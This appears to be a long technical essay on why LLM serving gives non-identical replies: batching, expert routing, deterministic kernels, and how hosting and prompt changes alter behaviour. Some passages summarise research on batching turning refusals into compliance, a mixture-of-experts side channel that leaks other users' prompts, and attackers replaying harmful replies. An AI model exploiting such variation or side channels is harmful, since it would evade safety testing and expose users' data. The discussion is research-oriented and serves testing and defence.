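One flipped token can send the rest of a reply a different way, so even a flip rate of 0.19% per token can change many replies. If flips are independent, the chance that none occurs in 300 tokens is 0.9981³⁰⁰, or about 0.57. About 43% of 300-token replies would therefore differ somewhere from the reply the model would have given by itself.

In a separate experiment, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often whole answers diverged. They trained an instruction-following version of the same small model further on grade-school mathematics problems, then had it answer 256 new ones in bfloat16. When the problems were run in batches of 32 instead of one at a time, 53.8% of the answers changed, although they averaged only 119 tokens. At 0.19% per token, the calculation predicts that about 20% would change.

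Most of the discrepancy comes from using the wrong per-token flip rate. The model had 197 flips in roughly 30,000 tokens, or about 0.65%. At that rate, independent flips would change 54% of 119-token answers, almost exactly the measured share. Training another copy to prefer wider gaps between its top two tokens reduced the flips to 128. The same calculation then predicts that 39% of answers would change, and the measured share was 38.1%. Assuming independent flips works well here as an average over many prompts, but the per-token rate doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

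For a given prompt, near ties occur at specific places in the text. The Feynman replies, for example, had no flips in their first 102 tokens across 1,000 attempts. A prompt with no near ties will get the same reply in any ordinary batch, while a prompt with several may get a different reply whenever the batch size changes. The 43% figure is therefore not the chance that a particular answer will change the next time someone asks.

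Longer answers give more opportunities for a flip. *MarginGate* reports a flip rate of 1.16% per token for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. If flips are independent, that rate is enough to change 90% of answers within 200 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when the serving configuration changed, over 90% of this model's answers to the same problems diverged in bfloat16, compared with only 2.2% in float32.

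### Does batching change refusals?

Batching matters much more if it can turn a refusal into compliance than if it only changes a reply's wording. In four linked studies, reported in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar examined whether it can. He used greedy decoding throughout and compared prompts that test safety, such as harmful requests, with ordinary questions of knowledge and reasoning. The ordinary questions let him distinguish a weakness in refusals from a general tendency for replies to vary.

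He began with three models of 1 to 3 billion weights and 31,410 scored replies. Changing the batch condition changed the automatic label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones, which seemed to show that refusals were unusually sensitive to batching. He then read 63 of the apparent changes himself and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different result.

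Kadadekar reports a corrected rate of about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600. That rate presumably refers to a smaller group than all 31,410 replies, since 17 out of 31,410 would be only 0.05%. It is a rough indication of scale because it rests on one person's judgment of 63 replies.

The apparent weakness of refusals disappeared when he extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as ordinary ones, which is close to equal. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. A model's type of safety training did not predict its rate, but the general tendency of its replies to change under batching did, with a correlation of 0.909. This fits the near-tie account, in which refusals change for the same reason as any other output. Flips from compliance to refusal (159) outnumbered flips from refusal to compliance (81).

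In the study of live scheduling, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch while the server continuously added and removed requests, as commercial servers do. He found no overall effect, but the test could not have detected a change smaller than 4.7 percentage points. He could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would tend to hide any effect. More worryingly, 28 of the 31 flips that had a clear direction went toward the unsafe answer. These flips are too few to outweigh the opposite pattern in the larger study, but they are a reason to repeat the test with better records of which requests shared a batch.

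To test the cause, his last study took 55 prompts whose labels had flipped before and reran them on one type of GPU, first with the standard kernels and then with batch-invariant ones. Twenty-two labels flipped with the standard kernels, but none did with the batch-invariant ones, which also left the wording of every reply unchanged. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these flips, at least in this version of vLLM and for these small models. The other 33 prompts did not flip again even with the standard kernels, so the prompts at risk seem to depend on the serving set-up.

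These rates are much lower than the 7.8% that Larsen found at temperature zero, partly because he counted flips differently and used larger models and an inconsistent judge. If his judge confused rewording with a change of decision as often as Kadadekar's scorer did, his rate would fall to about 2%. Nobody has checked Larsen's flips by hand in the same way, so the true rate for models of that size is uncertain.

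### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several groups of weights, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model in the Feynman test, has 235 billion weights but uses only about 22 billion of them for any one token.

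Near ties can also occur in the router. If two experts have almost equal scores, a last-digit change could send a token to a different group of weights, and the resulting change in the logits may be much larger than a rounding error. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes how the same input, run with the same weights, can go to different experts in the training software and the serving software, which widens the difference between their outputs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts the serving software picked and using the same ones in training. Both papers compare two pieces of software, so they show that routing is sensitive, but not that batching alone changes which experts are chosen.

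There is little direct evidence on batching. In Verma's first comparison, a dense Qwen model gave two different replies across his five batch conditions, and a mixture-of-experts one gave four. That contrast did not hold over five repeats, in which the dense models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave one and two distinct replies, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts, gave 3.8 on average. The models also differ in size and training, and Verma did not record which experts each token reached. His data are consistent with routing increasing the variation, but they fall well short of establishing it.

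In the Feynman test, the batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 replies identical without any special treatment of the router. Once the sums were the same, the choice of experts evidently was too. For that model and server, routing could amplify rounding differences but did not add a separate source of variation.

A GPU works most efficiently when its experts are equally busy, so some designs limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Tokens then compete for places, and how one is processed can depend on the others in the batch. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes how tokens can miss out under two routing methods. If each token is assigned to its highest-scoring experts, a token whose experts are all full goes through the layer without any expert processing it. If each expert is instead assigned its highest-scoring tokens, a token picked by several experts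 can displace another. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise for serving, in which other experts on the same GPU take the overflow.

In such a system, another customer's message can take a place that would have gone to part of the refund request. The reply then depends on the words in the other message as well as the size of the batch, even if the computer never rounds a number. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats this as a security hole. When experts choose their tokens from the whole batch, an attacker whose request is in that batch can exploit the competition for places to learn about someone else's prompt. A service avoids this problem if it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can take.

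### Is other people's traffic an input or noise?

Thinking Machines write that for an individual user, the other users are "not an 'input' to the system" but a nondeterministic property of it. They also call the server deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same set of replies. These statements are consistent because the first treats one user's message as the input, while the second treats everything the server receives as the input.

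There are good practical reasons to describe the traffic as noise. Customers can't see or control it, and in a dense model it carries no information about their question. To forecast the agent's behavior, it may be best to assign each flip a probability, as with sampling. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use the language of probability for this reason, although they stress that the shifts are not random and come from a small set of possible orders of addition.

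A defender of the determinacy premise could also argue that the weights define a mathematical function that, with unlimited precision, would give each prompt one set of logits regardless of other users' requests. On this view, the premise is true of the model, and a busy server computes the model imprecisely.

Every server only approximates the model's exact mathematical function, because it rounds its sums. This is also true when a request runs by itself, so there is no special reason to treat its reply as the model's real one. Using float32 would bring the calculation closer to the exact function, but customers receive the output of the software the company actually runs, and that software is part of κ. For a mixture-of-experts model with limited expert capacity, appealing to the exact function fails even in principle, because the function takes the whole batch as its input and doesn't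 assign an output to one customer's prompt by itself.

The duplicate test doesn't depend on whether anyone can see or control the traffic. Two copies of the refund agent with the same weights, the same ordinary kernels and the same message can give different replies because one is serving three people and the other thirty. The batch therefore has to stay in the fuller formula, as part of h, unless a developer removes its influence by using batch-invariant kernels and preventing competition for experts. The result under κ is then the same for every batch, so h no longer needs to include it.

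With ordinary kernels, whether the premise holds depends on the prompt. Of the bfloat16 shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded, 99.9% were no larger than 0.375. The gap between the model's top two options for this customer is 1.15, so a model with shifts of that size would look up the order at almost any time of day. If another customer's message put escalation within 0.01 of looking up the order, the weights and code would determine only that the agent does one or the other, and the number of people writing in at that moment could determine which.

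## Can identical outputs be guaranteed, and at what price?

The batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 Feynman replies identical by fixing the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Thinking Machines needed new kernels for only three operations, because most other steps in a forward pass treat each number separately and contain no long sums. Other teams have since made replies repeatable with mostly ordinary kernels, and one has written a proof that covers the whole serving program.

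### Fixing the order of every sum

RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers that represent each token, was the easiest of the three operations. The new kernel always computes each token's sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

Ordinary matrix multiplication libraries choose among many kernel configurations according to the shape of the matrices. Thinking Machines compiled one configuration and used it for every shape. This ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was larger at very small batch sizes.

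Attention, the step in which the calculation for one token draws on all the earlier ones, was the hardest step to make batch-invariant. Its sums grow with the text, so a kernel often has to split them between cores. An ordinary kernel divides the sum evenly, so with 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, it makes four pieces of 250. If the batch changes and the kernel uses two cores, it makes two pieces of 500 and adds the numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of a piece, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

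Thinking Machines measured the slowdown by sending 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard vLLM server took 26 seconds. The new kernels took 55 seconds, or 42 seconds (61.5% longer than the standard server) after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to make the kernels fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post by the SGLang developers, reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with its two faster attention kernels, though on different workloads. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and always one in the deterministic mode.

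Later measurements showed a larger slowdown. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the Thinking Machines kernel for matrix multiplication peaked at 194 trillion operations per second on their GPU, compared with 527 trillion for the standard kernel. They also showed that one request for a repeatable answer slows the others running with it. Ordinary SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests running together. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

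Large models often run across several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. Because of rounding, the total can depend on the order in which the GPUs' subtotals are added if there are three or more, but not if there are two. SGLang's mode was therefore repeatable on one or two GPUs and needed further work to be repeatable on more. At its release it also supported only dense models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

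### Fixing the shape of the batch

Most ordinary kernels have a weaker property that *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls position invariance. If the batch always has the same shape, a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch. A server can therefore keep its fast kernels if it always runs them on batches of the same shape.

The CoRun system processes each prompt by itself, so other customers' prompts can't affect the calculation. It then writes the reply one token at a time, filling the empty places in the batch with dummy entries. If the server has room for 64 requests and is writing replies to only three, the other 61 places hold dummies, and the arithmetic follows the same order as when the server is busy. Each request also keeps its own random-number state, so moving to another place in the batch does not change its draws.

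Zhao and colleagues timed one step of text generation for 32 requests on Qwen3-235B-A22B. It took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across their workloads, CoRun handled 15% to 324% more traffic than the batch-invariant approach. *BlockLock* (2026) describes how padding a batch to a fixed 256 places wastes computation on the empty ones, and this waste is greatest when few requests are running.

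### Checking the reply after writing it

LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate text quickly and corrects it before the customer sees it. Suppose the refund agent has one confirmed token, and the server generates three more in ordinary batches. A verifier then runs the same model on all four tokens in a block of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition, and makes its own choice of the token that follows each one.

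If all three new tokens match the verifier's, the server accepts them, along with a fourth that the verifier produced during the check. If the first matches but the second does not, the server keeps the first, takes the verifier's version of the second and discards the third. Each check therefore adds at least one confirmed token to the reply. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with the verifier's, because the two sets can differ in their last digits even when the tokens match, and that difference could change a later token.

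The verifier's version is no more accurate than the fast one, but it is the same every time. LLM-42 checks every token in the replies that need it, while the method of Chu and colleagues rechecks a token only when its lead over the next candidate is narrow.

The method adds little overhead because flips are rare. More than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. Checking 32 tokens at a time made the server recompute 6.81% of its tokens, and checking 256 at a time raised this to 46.41%, because the server must discard every token after an early flip in the stretch. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. The server checks only requests that require determinism. With one such request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary server's 931. When every request required determinism, it still beat SGLang's deterministic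 mode in seven of eight workloads.

LLM-42 cannot yet reuse stored results from one turn of a conversation in another, because it adds numbers in a different order when processing prompts than when generating replies. A refund agent that exchanges ten messages with a customer would have to reprocess the earlier messages each time. The prototype also briefly pauses all requests during each check, including those for which no check was requested.

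### Why invariant kernels are not enough

A kernel repeats its result only if it receives the same input, and the rest of the serving program determines that input. The scheduler may process a long prompt whole or in chunks. The cache may delete stored results to save memory, so the server must recompute them in a different way.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole program. Two requests with the same prompt and random-number state must receive bit-identical logits at every position that both replies reach. The weights, number format and all relevant hardware and software must be the same, but traffic, chunking and cache state may vary.

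Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with an attention kernel written in the language Triton, passed every test of batching and chunking. But only 3 of 384 pairs matched when they compared logits computed while the model wrote a reply with logits computed by reading the same text back as a prompt. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind. One cause was an attention kernel that chose its method partly by the length of the longest text in the batch, so one customer's long message could change the arithmetic for another customer's short one.

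These tests compared logits rather than replies, and most last-digit differences are too small to change which token greedy decoding picks. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the mode's intended use. But it shows that a "deterministic" setting may cover only some of the ways a server's work varies.

Their own engine, Vosti, comes with a proof in two parts. The first covers the scheduler and cache, and treats each GPU operation as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows that every step of the engine keeps each stored result equal to what the server would get by computing it again from the start of the text, so a customer's logits depend only on the text so far. The second part shows that the GPU operations do behave like such functions, because the kernels apply the same operations in the same order whatever else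 is in the batch.

Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated replies 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both ordinary servers. The proof took about 65,000 lines for a 14,000-line engine. It relies on an unverified compiler and assumes that no number overflows, which the engine does not check as it runs. The proof also does not show that the answers are right, and Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

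### Making flips rarer

Running the model in float32 also reduces the number of flips, at roughly twice the memory and computation. It left no flips in the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, but it only makes the shifts much smaller, so very close ties can still flip.

The other remedy is to change the weights. They did this by training a copy of their small model to produce wider gaps between the top two tokens, adding a penalty whenever the top token led the runner-up by less than 1.5 logits. This threshold is twice the shift that 99.9% of the batching errors stayed below, because the top token's logit could fall by that much while the runner-up's rose by the same amount.

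The penalty that cut the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1% also cut accuracy on 1,319 new problems from 35.94% to 33.06%. It discourages narrow leads without forbidding them, and the remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before. Pushing for wider leads soon damages the model. In another test, requiring a lead of 3 logits made its predictions of ordinary text 39.5% worse on a standard measure. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems, and the trained models had at most half a billion weights.

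### What each guarantee holds constant

| Remedy | What has to stay the same | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Weights, GPU type, software versions | Sums split between GPUs |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, at release | The same, plus the choice of attention kernel | More than two GPUs; mixture-of-experts models |
| CoRun | Weights, sampling settings, GPU type, software, number of GPUs | Any change to these |
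| LLM-42 | Weights, GPU type, software, size of the checked block | Reuse of stored results between turns |
| Vosti | Weights, number format, kernel settings, compiler, GPU type | More than one GPU; mixture-of-experts models |
| Float32 | No guarantee to preserve | Very close ties |
| Training for wider leads | No guarantee to preserve | Close ties; unfamiliar kinds of text |

None of these guarantees holds across a change of GPU type or kernel library. The same code may then give a different answer, although it should give that new answer every time.

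### The case against identical outputs

Some researchers think operators should not want identical outputs. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that a language model is a set of probabilities over many possible replies. A system that gives one fixed reply to each prompt hides the others, including correct answers the model nearly gave and dangerous ones it gives only rarely.

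Joshi and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from 17 models and four tasks from GLUE, an older test of language understanding. They reworded each question in several ways without changing the right answer. Each model answered once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling at temperature 0.7, where its most common answer counted. They divided the accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did not lower accuracy. GPT-4o's ratios were 0.87 to 0.93 with sampling and 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding. Most models also had higher ratios with sampling, though Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B did slightly better with greedy decoding on one task. In other experiments, they report gains of 10 to 30 percentage points from drawing several samples and choosing among them.

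The GLUE result is weaker than it looks, partly because a model can have a higher ratio while giving fewer right answers. A model that scores 90% on the original questions and 74% on the reworded ones has a ratio of 0.82, while one that scores 80% and 72% has a ratio of 0.90. Joshi and colleagues also asked for answers as a letter. If a model writes only the letter, greedy decoding already picks the most probable one, and a vote among ten samples is a noisy way to find it. So the gap must come from text the models wrote before the letter or from some other difference in the set-up.

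Deterministic output does not require greedy decoding. In SGLang's deterministic mode, each request can have its own seed. For every candidate token, the server computes a random-looking number from the seed, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total. With the right kind of noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. A tester could run the refund agent with seeds 1 to 10, get ten different replies and regenerate any of them later. They could also search 10,000 replies for a harmful one and replay it while looking for the cause. With ordinary kernels, the same seed might not reproduce the reply.

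Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish the randomness a developer chooses from the variation caused by rounding, and they want the spread of replies to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than "uncontrolled numeric noise". Batch-invariant arithmetic helps with that, since batching can change the probabilities the model computes. The researchers also call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging, for checking that an update has not broken anything, and for some kinds of training.

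In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights using the probability the model gave each token. If the serving and training software compute slightly different probabilities, the adjustment uses the wrong ones. In a test by Thinking Machines, training on mathematics problems collapsed partway through when the mismatch was left uncorrected. It ran smoothly with a statistical correction, and also when the two programs computed bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

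The remaining disagreement is about the default, and here Joshi and colleagues have a stronger point about safety. Testing a model with one greedy reply per prompt can miss a great deal, as the 10,000-sample tests by Angell and colleagues showed. A service that always gives the same reply also lets an attacker who has found a harmful one get it again every time. But when replies vary, the attacker can usually ask again, and a failure that repeats is easier for the developer to fix. The safety concerns are good reasons to test with many seeds and to avoid giving every customer the same seed, but they don't justify letting the number of people online affect the arithmetic.

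### Whose choice is the variation?

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty took the operations that caused flips on NVIDIA GPUs and ran them through Apple's Metal software. The results were identical to the last bit with and without batching, and they conclude that batch invariance is an implementation choice. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repeatability as "a tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

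The evidence that identical outputs can be guaranteed is strongest for dense models on one GPU, where Vosti has a proof. For the largest models, the evidence consists of tests. CoRun, for example, gave identical outputs on Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, both mixture-of-experts models. No one has shown that every commercial service could afford to guarantee identical outputs, but some developers already accept the extra cost where they need them. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software it uses to train DeepSeek-V4.

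So when batching makes a service give different greedy replies to the same prompt, its operator has usually chosen speed over repeatability, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. This supports the determinacy premise, because nothing about neural networks or GPUs forces replies to depend on the batch. But replies are independent of the batch only while the operator keeps the deterministic mode on. If the operator switches to faster kernels whenever the server is busy, other customers' requests can affect the replies again.

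## Does the same model behave the same wherever and whenever it is served?

An operator can keep the arithmetic the same and still change what customers receive. Other software chooses a server for each message, adds hidden instructions to the context and turns the model's text into actions, and companies revise all of it without changing the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of revisions that went wrong.

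### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why users complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API (an interface that other programs use to send requests to the model), Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Its engineers traced the complaints to three bugs, none of which changed the model's weights.

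From August 5, a bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, contexts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the system spread requests among servers sent many more of them there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A customer's risk depended on which company served the model, since the share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

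Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the server that had handled the earlier one. Someone whose conversation started on the wrong kind of server could therefore get poor answers for the rest of the session while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

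On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply to an English question could contain a Thai word or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining bug affected the choice of the next token. A large model runs across many chips, each holding some of the probabilities, so the chips have to exchange data to find the most probable tokens. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, which normally makes mistakes only among very unlikely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Engineers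 removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and the method began to leave out the most probable token on some requests.

Suppose this happened to the refund agent at temperature 1. Removing the order lookup spreads its probability of 0.637 over the other three options. Escalation rises from 0.202 to 0.556, and denial from 0.019 to 0.053. The logits are unchanged, but the agent denies nearly three times as many refunds on the affected requests.

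The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on factors unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had enabled debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark score can therefore stay steady while some customers get very odd replies.

### Changes above the model

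Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, deals with software one level up, in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a programmer who sent requests straight to the same model at the time would have seen no difference. Anthropic found three changes that had made the products worse:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. High effort had sometimes taken so long that the program appeared frozen. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found Claude less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
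- On March 26, it began to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. Claude carried on with its work while losing the record of why it had made earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt, the hidden text that a company places at the start of the context. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Together with other prompt changes, this hurt the quality of its programming, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

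Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the length limit. Anthropic then deleted lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one of many evaluations could be due to chance, but that is less likely when it appears in two models.

Changing a system prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 that began with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The new behavior started as soon as the new prompt was in place, without any retraining.

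Each of Anthropic's changes affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the decline in its evaluations or in its staff's own use of the product.

### One set of weights, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers in their late-2025 sample offered the open model DeepSeek-V3/R1.

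The Chinese developer Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of the companies that host its open model Kimi K2, after users complained about how the model called tools. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot AI's official API.

It scores how well a host agrees with the official API on when to call a tool. The score is twice the number of requests on which both call a tool, divided by the number on which the official API does plus the number on which the host does. If the official API calls a tool on 1,000 requests, a host does so on 800, and both do on 700, the score is 1,400 / 1,800, or 78%. Moonshot AI also records how many of the calls match the format the tool requires. The table gives some results from November 15, 2025, for Kimi-K2-0905.

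| Host | Agreement with the official API | Tool calls attempted | Calls in valid form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's official API | 84% on average, when run again | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Random sampling makes 100% agreement unlikely, and even the official API reached only 84% agreement with itself, but sampling can't explain a figure as low as 50.6%. Nebius's copy of the model called a tool about half as often as the official one. With another version, Kimi K2 Thinking, a host called Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for the official API. At that ratio, an agent that should look up an order on half of its requests would do so on about nine in ten.

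Moonshot AI competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so its results call for some caution. They also come from a single day. But two of the hosts in the table matched the official API on both measures, so the weights can behave as intended on other companies' machines.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to reproduce a model's official results on vLLM, a program for serving models. His first run produced 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official API. He found three causes for the shortfall, all in the software around the model.

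The largest involved the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens the model expects. The template should end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the setting for this marker. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The refund agent, for example, might have added another sentence to the customer's complaint instead of answering it.

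The next problem was that vLLM converted an empty message into a small data structure, and the template printed the structure's raw code into the prompt.

The last cause was in the tool-call parser, which reads the model's text and extracts the action. The parser expected a call to begin with a name such as "functions.search:2". Older messages in a conversation sometimes contained shorter names, which the model copied by writing "search:2". The parser failed on the missing prefix and discarded the call. The official API avoids this by renaming old calls before the model reads them. Two systems could therefore produce the same tokens and still act differently, because only one would carry out the search.

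After Kimi's developers repaired the template, the same weights produced about a thousand successful calls, more than four times as many as before. But the share of calls in valid form fell from 88% to 76%, because the broken system had attempted only 248 calls. A tester looking only at that share would have preferred the broken system. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request had not offered. Moonshot AI's service blocks these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can choose, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

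Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the later Kimi K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of users' odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, such as temperature. Moonshot AI's API now enforces fixed values for such settings when the model is reasoning. The company also found widespread differences between its API and other hosts' APIs, and concluded that the more open the weights and the more varied the hosts, "the less controllable the quality becomes".

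Templates have grown more complicated since then. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that Kimi K3 needs a program instead of the usual text template to encode messages, tool definitions and tool results with exact control tokens.

### Weights at lower precision

Hosts may also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and speed up the calculation. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those values run from −1 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. This error is the same on every request, unlike the rounding errors from batching, which change with the traffic.

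Quantization changes the numbers in θ, so a host that sells an 8-bit copy under the original name has changed the weights as well as the code, although most customers would say it was the same model. Low precision can also be part of the developer's design. Kimi K3's expert layers, for example, run natively in a 4-bit format, so a host that uses that format is serving the model as designed.

Customers often can't tell which version of a model they are using. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may serve 8-bit or smaller versions without saying so. Moonshot AI's tables don't help much, because a host's score combines the effects of precision, templates, parsers and settings.

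Short tests are also poor at detecting this kind of damage, because small errors, such as the flips that batching causes, have more chances to affect a long answer. Moonshot AI now includes a set of long mathematics problems in its tests for this reason.

### Several models behind one name

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router in ChatGPT that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI said it continued to train the router on signals such as users switching models, and that smaller versions took over when someone reached a usage limit.

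Companies can also route requests for safety reasons. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen. A company can also use a less capable fallback model for requests that a classifier flags as dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, so a harmless customer who uses a violent figure of speech may get a different model from one who doesn't.

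The odds of any particular reply are then a mixture. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, write it as

P(reply) = (1 − π) × P_main(reply) + π × P_sub(reply),

where π is the probability that the request goes to the substitute model. If the main model denies 2% of a certain kind of refund, the substitute denies 10%, and 30% of requests go to the substitute, customers see a denial rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. Neither model has that rate by itself.

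Routing is compatible with the determinacy premise if the router never changes and its output depends only on the context. The router and all the models then form one larger function, and θ can stand for all their weights. But two people who send the same message may get different models because one has used up an allowance, which the message, weights and code don't determine. A router that the company keeps training may also send the same message to a different model next month.

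Some sellers swap models without saying so. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5. The shadow APIs' performance differed from that of the official services by up to 47.21%, and their models failed identity checks in 45.83% of tests. Three services are too few to represent the market, but a customer of one of them could be wrong about which weights produced the answers.

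### Watching an API from outside

An outsider can't inspect the weights or the code, but can ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers shift. Comparing whole replies takes many samples, because random sampling makes replies vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper method for services that reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Of the models they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% revealed them.

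Every hour, researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the token probabilities. These numbers vary even on a healthy server because of batching, so the researchers compared one day's averages with the next day's. They reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

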